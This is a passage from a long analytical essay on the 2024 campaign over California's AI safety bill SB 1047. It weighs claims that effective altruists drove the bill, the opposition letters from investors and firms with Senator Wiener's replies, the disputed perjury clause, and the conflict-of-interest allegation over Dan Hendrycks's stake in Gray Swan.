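The threshold in SB 1047, 10^26 operations, was a thousand times higher. If that many operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's two thresholds imply, then 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford. If CAIS wanted to regulate models of that size, SB 1047 would not have done so.

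The agency that could revise the number of operations could not change the $100 million floor, so the smaller models would have stayed exempt until the legislature passed another law. This is evidence against the suspicion that CAIS meant to set a high threshold and lower it later. Calvin also pointed out that many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability (under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful) or government testing of models. SB 1047 contained none of these.

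Developers of open models still had reason to worry. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and wanted Newsom to sign the bill, thought the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was too high. He said it was possibly unfair to Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models, because Meta would have stayed responsible for most modified copies. On the same episode, Ball raised a subtler problem: the state might decide that a proper audit must examine how customers use a model, which the publisher of an open model cannot know. The publisher would then fail the audit through no fault of its own. Ball admitted he had not thought this through in detail, but the gap in the text is real and does not depend on CAIS's view of open models.

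CAIS's position on open release is less clear than Ball suggests. Some of his evidence concerns other organisations, such as Gladstone AI, a firm that had suggested making it a felony to release certain open models. Labenz noted that Hendrycks had recently worked on safeguards that users of an open model could not easily remove. If that research succeeded, a company like Meta could publish its models with less risk of misuse. Someone who only wanted to end open release would be unlikely to work on this, though someone who thought open release was currently dangerous might.

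### Support outside the movement

Ball wrote that almost all relevant parties outside the effective-altruist community had opposed the bill for months. Many had opposed it, including most of the investors and founders who spoke up. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee had recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in the spring. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded on 19 August, Calvin named as supporters the Service Employees International Union, one of the largest unions in the country, the Latino Community Foundation, and the AI start-ups Imbue and Notion.

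The list of supporters kept growing. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed a coalition that included the National Organization for Women, the food workers' and iron workers' unions, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk had also endorsed the bill, which especially pleased Alexander because nobody could present Musk as a Democrat who wanted to crush progress. Alexander also reports a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

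Some of these supporters had closer ties to the sponsors than it appeared. Hendrycks advised Musk's AI company, xAI, and Alexander suspects that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Alexander also describes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a prominent Hollywood supporter, as a long-time effective altruist. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman.

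Ball gave little weight to the actors' support. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members "in the final innings", and that some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe but supported the bill because they liked anything that would hurt AI. He was right about the timing, as *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024) covered the campaign on 24 September, five days before the veto and almost four weeks after the legislature had finished with the text. Ball's remark does not apply to the unions and technology companies that the Senate committee had counted in the spring.

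People who joined in September cannot have shaped the bill, so their support is not evidence of who wrote it. It does show that someone could want SB 1047 without accepting effective altruism, and the actors who dismissed catastrophic risk are better evidence of this than a scientist who fears extinction. Their support is poor evidence that the bill was good. Even Alexander thought the letter to the governor read as though the union would back almost any law against AI, however little it had to do with its members' worries about copied voices and lost jobs.

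### From origin to merit

Even if Ball had been right on every point about the bill's history, it would not follow that California should reject the bill. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin when the reasons for and against it are available. Anyone can judge the bill's whistleblower clause, for instance, by reading it.

Legislators often cannot check every claim, though, and then a claim's source is useful evidence. SB 1047 depended on forecasts about what future models might do, which few people in Sacramento could assess. If most of the experts who offered such forecasts drew on the same donor and the same circle of colleagues, agreement among five of them was weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Ball described that circle as an echo chamber. Legislators can address this problem by asking other experts. Ball praised the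 US Senate for doing so in 2023, when its "Insight Forums" heard more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups, and he thought Sacramento had done nothing comparable.

A bill's vague language is another reason to look at its sponsors. Calvin acknowledged that "reasonable care" was vague, which he called both a bug and a feature. He said guidance from the Government Operations Agency would help give it meaning. Such guidance is not formally binding, but a court may consult it when deciding whether a developer was careless. Ball warned in his essay that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. If the sponsors' allies were likely to write the guidance, a developer could learn something from their views on acceptable risk that it could not learn from the statute.

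On the podcast, however, Ball worried that hospitals, lawyers, teachers and government employees might use the new powers to protect themselves from competition by AI, or that officials with little expertise might produce a checklist that companies completed while missing the real danger. Neither scenario involves effective altruists controlling the agency. Both are reasons not to give vague powers to an office that mostly handled the state's internal administration, and they would apply equally to a bill from the Chamber of Commerce.

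A sponsor's aims also help to predict what it will ask for next. Calvin believed that many opponents objected less to the details of SB 1047 than to what might follow it, in California or in other states. The 10^23 proposal was not in the bill, but it is relevant to that worry because it suggests what CAIS might have wanted next. That is a reason to resist a later amendment, or to write the limits into the statute, as Wiener did with the dollar thresholds. It counts against the original bill only if passing that bill would make a later change much harder to stop. Ball made a version of this argument when he compared regulating models to being "a little bit pregnant". He argued that even a light rule would be a radical step because it would start a different kind of regulation.

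That argument does not depend on any claim about effective altruism, and neither do his other main objections on the podcast. He doubted that a state should regulate a national industry, and he had not seen enough evidence that AI would advance fast enough to justify the cost. He also said the bill was "very much improved" since February and that California was considering worse ones. Someone who heard only the podcast would have heard a serious case against SB 1047 without learning that its critics considered the sponsors sinister.

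Ball's tone towards the sponsors' movement also changed after the veto. In the essay he had called it "structurally power-seeking", a phrase he took from an OpenAI employee. In the later passage that Alexander quotes, he described AI safety advocates as broadly pro-science and long-term friends of technological progress. He suggested that they split the bill into smaller pieces and try again with audits, whistleblower protection or transparency rules, and he expected serious work on any one of these to produce something sensible.

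## June to August 2024: how investors and technology firms used the charge

On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball had argued against SB 1047 without relying on its sponsors' connections to effective altruism. The investors and technology firms that campaigned against the bill that summer also made different arguments in different settings. They wrote to legislators about thresholds, liability and open models. Those who brought up effective altruism did so on podcasts and social media.

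### What the firms told legislators

The campaign picked up in June, after the Senate had passed the bill. Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in very young companies, organised a letter from AI start-ups. More than 140 founders signed it, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Politico's newsletter that the "grassroots letter" had taken less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech" (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The published extracts from the letter deal with liability, perjury, vague wording and open models, and none mentions effective altruism.

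Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and a16z in an open letter dated 1 July. a16z (2024) answered on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that the bill would reach start-ups, expose developers to new civil and criminal liability, disadvantage open models and violate the US Constitution. He did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors or their donors. He wrote that a16z was confident Wiener meant to protect Californians, which he called "a laudable goal".

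OpenAI (2024) sent its letter on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Washington should regulate the most advanced models, because weapons risks are a national security matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry. He supported the bill's aim of safe development and thanked Wiener's staff for their engagement. He did not mention effective altruism either, although two of the directors who had dismissed the company's chief executive nine months earlier had links to it.

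In a five-page letter in June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties on publishers of open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) reported Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The quoted passages from Meta and Google concern the bill's effects. The Markup also mentions a long letter from Microsoft but does not quote it.

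Other opponents wrote in the same style, sometimes in the same words. *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published in June by the free-market think tank R Street, and the August letter from the venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), both warned of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy". Somebody had evidently circulated a draft, which did not mention effective altruism.

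The signatories were writing to legislators whose votes they wanted, and in several cases to Wiener himself, so accusing him of working for a fringe movement was unlikely to help. Their letters show which arguments the firms expected to work in Sacramento, but not what the signatories privately thought of the sponsors.

### Podcasts, posts and a campaign site

a16z put out a podcast episode on the bill on 6 June, which Midha and Harris (2024), in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, introduced as a guide to "everything the tech community needs to know". Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, was the guest. In the edited transcript, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and its safety concerns "largely science fiction". He did not attribute those concerns to effective altruists. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group,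 made the same complaint in August in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, comparing the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Someone who thought the feared risks were fictional did not need a theory about who had spread them.

The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Its main claim, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, was that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development".

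When someone posted a list of organisations with ties to effective altruism that supported the bill, Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Tan gave no argument and presumably expected his followers to supply one. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted the tweet in mid-July.

Martin Casado, another general partner at a16z, made the charge at length on a podcast hosted by Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan, who also worked at a16z. They recorded the episode, *EP 85*, the day after OpenAI's letter came out and released it as the Assembly passed the bill. When Ramamurthy asked who was funding SB 1047, Casado answered that it was "the classic Baptist and Bootleggers that Marc likes to talk about", meaning Andreessen's model from the year before. He traced the fear of AI to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher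 Nick Bostrom that predates today's language models. He said rich donors had then built a "pretty large funding apparatus" around it, and named Moskovitz, Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and, "to some extent", LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. He said some of the money had gone to an institute whose name he got wrong, evidently the Center for AI Safety. He added that these people were tied to effective altruism, which the automatic transcript renders as "the effect of altruism".

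Casado gave no amounts and cited no grant for the bill itself. He also had trouble finding a bootlegger. He turned to Wiener, whose work on housing he admired, but did not say what the senator would earn from the bill. He later called the bill "a political gambit by one person". That differs from Andreessen's accusation, since nearly every politician who carries a bill hopes to gain something from it. Anthropic fitted the model better. Casado said that if the law required developers to make their best effort on safety, courts would look to the company that spent the most on it, and smaller firms would have to keep up.

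His answer about funders took about two minutes of a 54-minute episode, and he spent most of the rest on policy. Krishnan, who also opposed the bill, put the supporters' arguments to him and sometimes corrected him. Still, Krishnan called SB 1047 a projection of "the EA versus optimism debates", and at the end described it as "one sort of minor extremist school of thought" that had nearly become law because one person in power took it up.

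| Speaker | Setting | Date in 2024 | Main argument | Effective altruism named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midha (a16z) | a16z's podcast | 6 June; transcript 19 June | Thresholds, liability, regulatory capture | Not in the edited transcript |
| Y Combinator and founders | Letter to legislators | June | Perjury, vague terms, open models | Not in the published extracts |
| Meta | Letter to Wiener | June | Missing standards, duties on open models | Not in the published extracts |
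| a16z | stopsb1047.com | By early July | China would overtake the US | Not in Transformer's description |
| Tan (Y Combinator) | Tweet | By 15 July | Effective altruists support the bill | Yes |
| a16z | Letter to Wiener | 2 August | Thresholds, perjury, liability, commerce between states | No |
| Google | Letter to lawmakers | By 12 August | Harm to California as a place to develop AI | Not in the published extracts |
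| Microsoft | Letter to lawmakers | By 12 August | Not quoted by The Markup | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Letter to Wiener | 21 August | Federal regulation, national security | No |
| Casado (a16z) | Krishnan and Ramamurthy's podcast | About 22 August | No proof of new risks; donors' influence | Yes |
| Krishnan (a16z) | The same podcast | About 22 August | Rules grow in unpredictable ways | Yes |

The charge also seems to be absent from a16z's own podcast and website, so its use did not depend simply on whether the format was a letter or a podcast. Tan and Casado used it when speaking for themselves to people in the technology industry. Casado insisted that nobody at the firm had told him to campaign against the bill and that it was "100% a personal issue".

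a16z described the bill's standard of assurance more carefully in its letter than on its podcast. Midha had told listeners that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. *Lies and deception*, by Garrison Lovely and a co-author, pointed out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that clause in his August letter, but complained that it explained too little.

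### The substantive objections and Wiener's answers

Whether the bill would reach small companies was the most contested point. The Y Combinator letter warned that courts could apply it even to "pedestrian software" such as a recommendation algorithm. Wiener replied that a model had to pass both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and that no publicly released model had yet used that many operations. Ramaswamy answered that $100 million was no longer a large sum in AI, since several of a16z's start-ups had raised more. But start-ups don't spend all the money they raise on training one model. Midha raised a better point by asking whether the $100 million included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final text partly answered him by counting only the cost of computing.

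a16z was right that the July text had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and Wiener added one in the August amendments. Its warning about how many models this would catch was wrong, though. a16z said at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. Those companies had used the computing to train new models. The threshold concerned computing spent on modifying a model that the bill already covered, and by Wiener's account nobody had released one.

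Ramaswamy also compared the threshold with export controls from the 1990s, which banned sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those rules limited a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted all the operations in a training run. At the speed Ramaswamy's footnote gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. The comparison still supports the narrower point that fixed numbers in technology law go out of date. To address this, the bill let a state agency revise the operation count, which a16z disliked because the agency might lower it.

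Casado made a more fundamental objection on the podcast, saying there was no evidence that a model's size had anything to do with its danger. He said someone could spend $1 million training a small model on classified data and produce something worse than a harmless $100 million chatbot. Wiener had defended the threshold more modestly, as a way to exempt models that tests had already shown to lack dangerous abilities. Both could be right, because a size limit is an easy way to spare small developers paperwork but would still have missed the small model Casado described.

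Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever its size. He wrote that SB 1047 allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and only if the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Ramaswamy replied that contracts usually shield software companies from negligence claims over purely financial losses, and that the bill added fines of up to 30 per cent of a model's computing cost and court orders to delete the model. Wiener seems to have described the July text as milder than it was. The limits on fines came only in August, and even the final bill let the Attorney General seek a court order without waiting for a catastrophe.

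Y Combinator also claimed that companies outside California would escape the rules, which would give developers a reason to leave. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does. Ramaswamy said he could find no such condition in the text. He concluded both that developers could avoid the law by moving away and that it placed "tremendous" burdens on interstate commerce. Courts can strike down a state law if such burdens clearly outweigh its local benefits. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but his two conclusions are in tension because the easier the law was to escape, the less it would have burdened the rest of the country.

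Wiener's reply was weakest on the complaint that the bill was vague. He wrote that he had tried to make the language precise, and he invited both firms to suggest something better. Ramaswamy said the text didn't explain how much assurance, short of certainty, was reasonable. Wiener soon replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so the complaint evidently had some merit.

On open models, opponents focused on the shutdown duty. The AI Alliance complained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill did not say how a developer could shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener said the duty was never meant to cover those copies and that he had amended the text to make this "crystal clear". Ramaswamy read the amendment as exempting only modified versions, so that the duty still applied to exact copies. In the bill that reached the governor, the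 duty covered only copies the developer controlled.

Some of those who worried about open models were not hostile to the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software, told Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development and wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open-source community. Yacine Jernite, a Hugging Face researcher, told Goldman that making developers more accountable matched his company's past positions. He criticised the drafters for picturing only large companies, when public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

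Many opponents wanted the state to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Ramaswamy noted that building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network is already a crime. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, favoured rules against fake pornography made without consent, and Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with those harms. In his letter he objected that neither firm had proposed a realistic way to handle a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Punishing the culprit afterwards is a poor remedy for a thousand deaths, but a16z could answer that nobody had yet shown that a model greatly helped a determined criminal.

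### The claim that developers could go to jail

The campaign's most alarming claim came from the Y Combinator letter, in which the founders wrote that the bill's perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Geek News Central reproduced the passage.

Wiener called this "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". He explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct", though he preferred the legal term "willfulness". His remaining objection was narrower. The bill required a company to certify, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of the harms its model might reasonably cause. He argued that nobody can know these things precisely, so an executive might fear prosecution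 for leaving out some unlikely disaster. Lawyers would tell the executive to list everything, and the certificates would become long and useless. He cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much.

That is a reasonable case against the clause, but it concerns fear and paperwork, and does not show that anyone would go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company, was more accurate. It asked how developers could swear they had met a requirement they did not understand, and warned that perjury itself could lead to jail time. Even a16z's introduction to its June podcast got the law roughly right, saying that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the regulator could lead to jail.

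Brookings dismissed the idea that the new regulator could jail developers for "thoughtcrime" as hyperbole. The founders' version was less extreme but also exaggerated, because it didn't mention that perjury requires a lie. Wiener still removed the perjury penalty in August. The false claims had drawn attention to a real weakness in the clause, and removing it took little away from the bill.

### What the charge added to the case

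Critics could make all of these objections without calling the bill effective-altruist, but the charge offered an explanation of its backers' motives. Asked who was behind SB 1047, Casado described a belief, a group of donors and an institute, and concluded that "they believe they know better than, they believe they know better than we do". This helped him explain why the bill existed when, in his view, nobody had shown that AI posed a new kind of risk. The charge was less useful against the bill's most eminent supporters. When Krishnan brought up Hinton and Bengio, Casado did not call them effective altruists but said they were Canadian academics with no experience of technology policy, who would not have to live under the law.

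The charge may also have given different critics a common name for what they opposed. This is an inference from Krishnan's contrast between EA and optimism, since an investor, an open-source programmer and a founder worried about legal bills could all call themselves optimists. But there is little sign that critics outside the investors' circle adopted the name. Hugging Face and Mozilla said they shared the bill's goals, and the trade associations already had common wording in a draft they seem to have circulated. The label "Little Tech" served a similar purpose in public, and let wealthy investors present themselves as spokesmen for small companies. Transformer noted that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill and that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI.

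It is harder to establish whether the charge also gave opponents a reason not to negotiate, but some clearly negotiated little. On 1 July Wiener wrote that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from a16z and Y Combinator. He had approached Y Combinator in 2023, before he introduced the bill, which casts doubt on Casado's claim that it was "kept pretty secret", although a16z itself joined the discussion later. Wiener complained to Lawfare that some opponents' whole approach was "get off my lawn". a16z's August letter contained plenty of legal criticism but hardly any replacement wording, though Ramaswamy offered to keep talking.

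No public document connects this reluctance with effective altruism. The connection is plausible, since someone who thinks a bill's sponsors want to stop AI altogether will treat any compromise as a first step toward that. But opponents had other reasons to refuse. The California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and argued for a national approach. Krishnan thought that even light regulation tends to grow in ways its drafters never intended, and cited Europe's privacy law as a well-intentioned measure that ended up helping the largest companies. Ng felt, after speaking to Wiener, that the changes had not addressed his concerns.

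Supporters also attributed their opponents' views to motive. Lovely and his co-author accused a16z of putting profit before truth, although they named Ball as a critic who argued in good faith. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Casado's position lends some support to Hendrycks's prediction, because he still opposed SB 1047 a week after Wiener had dropped the perjury penalty and the new regulator. But his main objection was that researchers did not yet understand what risks AI added, which no amendment could have resolved.

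## July 2024: the conflict-of-interest allegation against Dan Hendrycks

In July 2024, Pirate Wires alleged that Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from SB 1047. Hendrycks led both CAIS and the Action Fund, and he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for testing and securing AI models. When Casado applied the Baptist-and-bootlegger model to the bill in August, he had trouble naming anyone who would profit from it.

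This accusation differed from the claim that SB 1047 was an effective-altruist bill. A person may support a law out of fear of extinction without profiting from it, and a company founder may support it for money whatever his beliefs. Critics could make both arguments against Hendrycks, but they needed separate evidence for each.

### From launch to divestment

Gray Swan worked in stealth until it announced its public launch on 16 July 2024. By then Hendrycks had been promoting SB 1047 for months. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long thread on X defending its provisions and linked to an Action Fund page that urged visitors to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which approved it nine to one the same day, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*.

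People on X soon suggested that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He replied on Wednesday 17 July, comparing the audits in SB 1047 to the work of the accounting firm PwC. An auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough. In another reply he wrote that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in any such work as an adviser.

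Pirate Wires (2024) published Brandon Gorrell's article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, on Friday 19 July. Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a bigger role than "advisor", the term used in Hendrycks's posts. The article's title treated the conflict as a fact, but in the text Gorrell wrote only that there "could be" one.

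The article was also inconsistent about who wrote SB 1047. According to the summary at the top, the Action Fund helped draft it, but further down Gorrell wrote that the fund had written it "in all but name", the phrase Ball used in August.

Pirate Wires later added two editor's notes. One corrected a statement that the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could designate outside auditors. Gorrell may have been working from an older version of the bill, because amendments in June had given the division the job of accrediting them. The other, added after Calvin objected, clarified that Wiener had contacted CAIS before it set up the Action Fund. Neither note changed the claim about Gray Swan.

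In a statement on 25 July, nine days after its launch, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047. The company said that it was not a compliance auditor and would not become one, and that its business model was independent of the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

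### How the bill was supposed to make him money

Gorrell argued that SB 1047 would require developers to test their models and hire outside auditors, and that developers would buy testing tools to satisfy those auditors. Gray Swan already had two suitable products: Shade, which probes a model for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Hendrycks would therefore profit as a part-owner, Gorrell argued, and if Gray Swan's tests became the industry standard, he would also have great influence over which models counted as safe.

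The first step is correct, though the audit requirement would not have applied until January 2028. The bill as amended on 3 July required developers to hire a third party each year for what Plural Policy summarises as an "independent audit of compliance". The duty to test models would have applied earlier.

The audit requirement, which critics thought was the provision most useful to Hendrycks, was added after the original draft. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the bill in print provided only for "optional" accreditation of auditors and that the committee's own amendments made outside audits mandatory. The sponsors may have encouraged this change, since the committee had consulted them about at least one other clause. The case against Hendrycks is a little stronger on testing, because the bill already required developers to specify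 their safety tests before the committee amended it.

Hendrycks's comparison with PwC fits the July bill fairly well, because checking whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol is the kind of work accountants do. But the June text also required the protocol to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. An auditor who had to certify compliance with the whole law could hardly avoid asking whether the tests were sufficient. So the bill did not separate checking a company's conduct from judging the quality of its tests as neatly as he suggested.

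The distinction also did not address tools. Gorrell argued that a firm like PwC would need data that somebody had first collected with a tool like Shade, so Gray Swan could profit from the audits without performing any. Gray Swan's statement that it would not design products to meet the bill's *auditing* requirements also left out the *testing* requirements, which were the more likely source of customers.

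The claim that developers would have to buy such tools is weaker. SB 1047 did not require any commercial product, and a developer could have written its own tests. The Assembly committee noted that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures the leading companies already claimed to follow. A law that requires work companies already do creates less new business for suppliers than one that requires new work. A company might still want an outside supplier, if only because a court may find independent test results more convincing.

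Gorrell reported that Gray Swan had a contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their models could enable serious cyberattacks, so the company was already selling something close to what the bill would have required. The contract is better evidence for Gorrell's case than the names of Gray Swan's two products, because it shows that a buyer concerned with AI safety would pay for the work.

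His worry about standards also had some basis in the text. Under the June version, developers had to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the federal standards institute and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". In its August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the industry lacked standard measures of AI safety, which would make audits hard. Whoever supplied those measures could have influenced how courts and auditors judged a developer's care. But a research nonprofit like CAIS looks more like a standard-setting organisation than a start-up with products to sell does, and Hendrycks would have led CAIS whether or not he owned any of Gray Swan.

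### The size of the market

In July 2024 the bill would have covered nobody. The Assembly committee wrote that a model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any then existing to qualify. The largest models in a16z's letter were somewhat closer to the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, at more than 3 × 10^25. The letter also cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations would reach the threshold in about ten months and one at a tenth of the threshold in about twenty, so the first covered models would have appeared between mid-2025 and early 2026.

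The $100 million minimum would have kept the number of covered developers low even as computing became cheaper. Google, Meta and OpenAI would almost certainly have been covered, and Anthropic and Musk's xAI probably would have been too. With Amazon, Microsoft and a few foreign companies that did business in California, the total might have been ten or twelve by 2028, when the July text would have required the first audits. The true figure could have been half or twice that.

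Twelve contracts the size of the British one would have brought in about £1.5 million. If each developer had spent one per cent of the $100 million minimum on outside tests, the total would have been $12 million a year, and Gray Swan would have had to compete for it. That could matter a great deal to a new company, but it was a small market compared with the one Gray Swan said it wanted. Gray Swan wanted to serve AI developers of every size, and SB 1047 exempted nearly all of them.

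How much Hendrycks could have gained also depended on how many developers SB 1047 covered. Some opponents said it would reach a large number of start-ups, which would have given Gray Swan far more potential customers. But Brookings listed claims about which developers the bill covered among the four most significant misrepresentations of it. A critic who accepted that the bill applied to only a few giant companies also had to accept that Hendrycks stood to gain fairly little from it.

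### What kind of conflict

Conflicts of interest differ in seriousness. In an actual conflict, someone's private interest already competes with a duty they are carrying out. A potential conflict becomes actual only if something else happens first. An apparent conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would suspect that an interest is affecting someone's judgement, whether or not it is.

Hendrycks was not a public official, and legislators do not expect a bill's sponsor to be neutral. He did have a duty to serve CAIS's charitable purpose and to be candid with the legislators who relied on his technical knowledge. His shares in Gray Swan would have conflicted with those duties if they had tempted him to prefer a clause that helped the company over one that made AI safer. Gorrell did not identify such a clause. The mandatory audit is the obvious candidate, but the committee claimed credit for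 it, and Hendrycks publicly described it as a modest check on whether companies kept their word, which seems unlikely to promote a market for sophisticated tests.

The evidence therefore supports a potential conflict and a clear apparent one. Hendrycks could gain from the law only if the bill passed, developers bought outside tools, and Gray Swan won their business. Some stricter professional codes treat any overlap between a person's investments and advice as an actual conflict, even if it never changes their conduct. By that standard, he had an actual conflict whenever he promoted the bill while holding the stake. This would show that he had a reason to be biased, but not that money explained his support. He had been warning about extinction from AI since at least May 2023, when CAIS published its statement on the subject.

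### Whether giving up the stake was enough

Divestment removed the most direct incentive, because a larger market for Gray Swan's products would no longer make Hendrycks richer if he gave up all his equity and took no pay. The company did not say who would receive the shares or whether anyone would pay for them, which matters because he could have made a profit by selling. In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, published in November, Goldman (2024) mentioned his promise to divest but did not give the value of the stake either.

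After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because of the controversy. Alexander corrected this in a footnote, explaining that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down, and his own account is the only support for that figure. If he did refuse it, money is a less likely explanation for his support of SB 1047, though he still kept his interest in Gray Swan until critics noticed it.

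His later conduct also counts somewhat in his favour. He kept backing the bill after he had agreed to give up the shares, although dropping it that week would have looked like a confession. The enrolled text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that in August Wiener made the annual audits start two years earlier, in January 2026. A supplier of testing tools would have welcomed the change, but by then Hendrycks had announced that he was giving up his stake. He also told Goldman that his advisory jobs came without equity. xAI paid him $1 a year, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company he joined as an adviser after the veto, paid him $12.

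Divestment did not change anything Hendrycks had done before 25 July, and he remained close to the people who ran Gray Swan. It also did not address Gorrell's concern about standards. Hendrycks said he had worked with Scale AI on evaluating the safety and capabilities of models, so he could help set the industry's tests without owning shares in any company. Critics could reasonably object to one person having so much influence, but he could not have reduced that influence by selling an investment.

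Hendrycks should have disclosed his stake in Gray Swan sooner. He testified on 2 July, two weeks before the launch, when few people outside the company would have known that he had co-founded an AI security business. The committee's procedures may not have required him to mention it. The chair asked additional witnesses at the start of the hearing to state their name, organisation and position on the bill, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). But a legislator would want to know that a witness part-owned a company that might sell to the businesses the bill regulated. Gray Swan's secrecy was a poor excuse, because Hendrycks could have described the business in general terms or let a colleague testify. Gorrell did not report whether Hendrycks had told Wiener privately.

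The late disclosure did limited harm. The full Assembly, the Senate in its final vote, and the governor all made their decisions more than a month after Gorrell's article. Only the committees and senators who had voted by early July voted without this information.

### The same test for the opponents

Opponents of SB 1047 also had money at stake, sometimes much more. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that the funds it managed had holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. If the bill had raised those firms' costs or discouraged open models, some of the holdings would have lost value. The firm also objected to the audits that Hendrycks might have profited from, and it had a financial reason to do so whether or not its legal arguments were right.

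a16z's interest was larger and more direct than Hendrycks's by the test applied to him. It already owned the companies' shares, so the bill could affect it even if no new market developed. But a venture capital firm has a duty to make money for its investors, so a16z was doing its job when it opposed a law that might reduce their returns. Its interest was consistent with its duty, so it had no conflict of interest in the strict sense, though legislators still had good reason to check what it told them about the public interest.

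a16z's defenders could reply that everybody knew about its financial interest. The firm described its holdings in the second paragraph of its letter, and anyone who hears an investor complain about regulation can allow for the investor's motives. Hendrycks spoke as the head of a nonprofit, and people gave his warnings more weight because he seemed to have no financial interest. His undisclosed stake was therefore more misleading than a16z's much larger disclosed one. This is a sound reason to judge his silence more harshly, but it does not make a16z's arguments more reliable, and it would not justify discounting what Hendrycks said after he gave up his shares.

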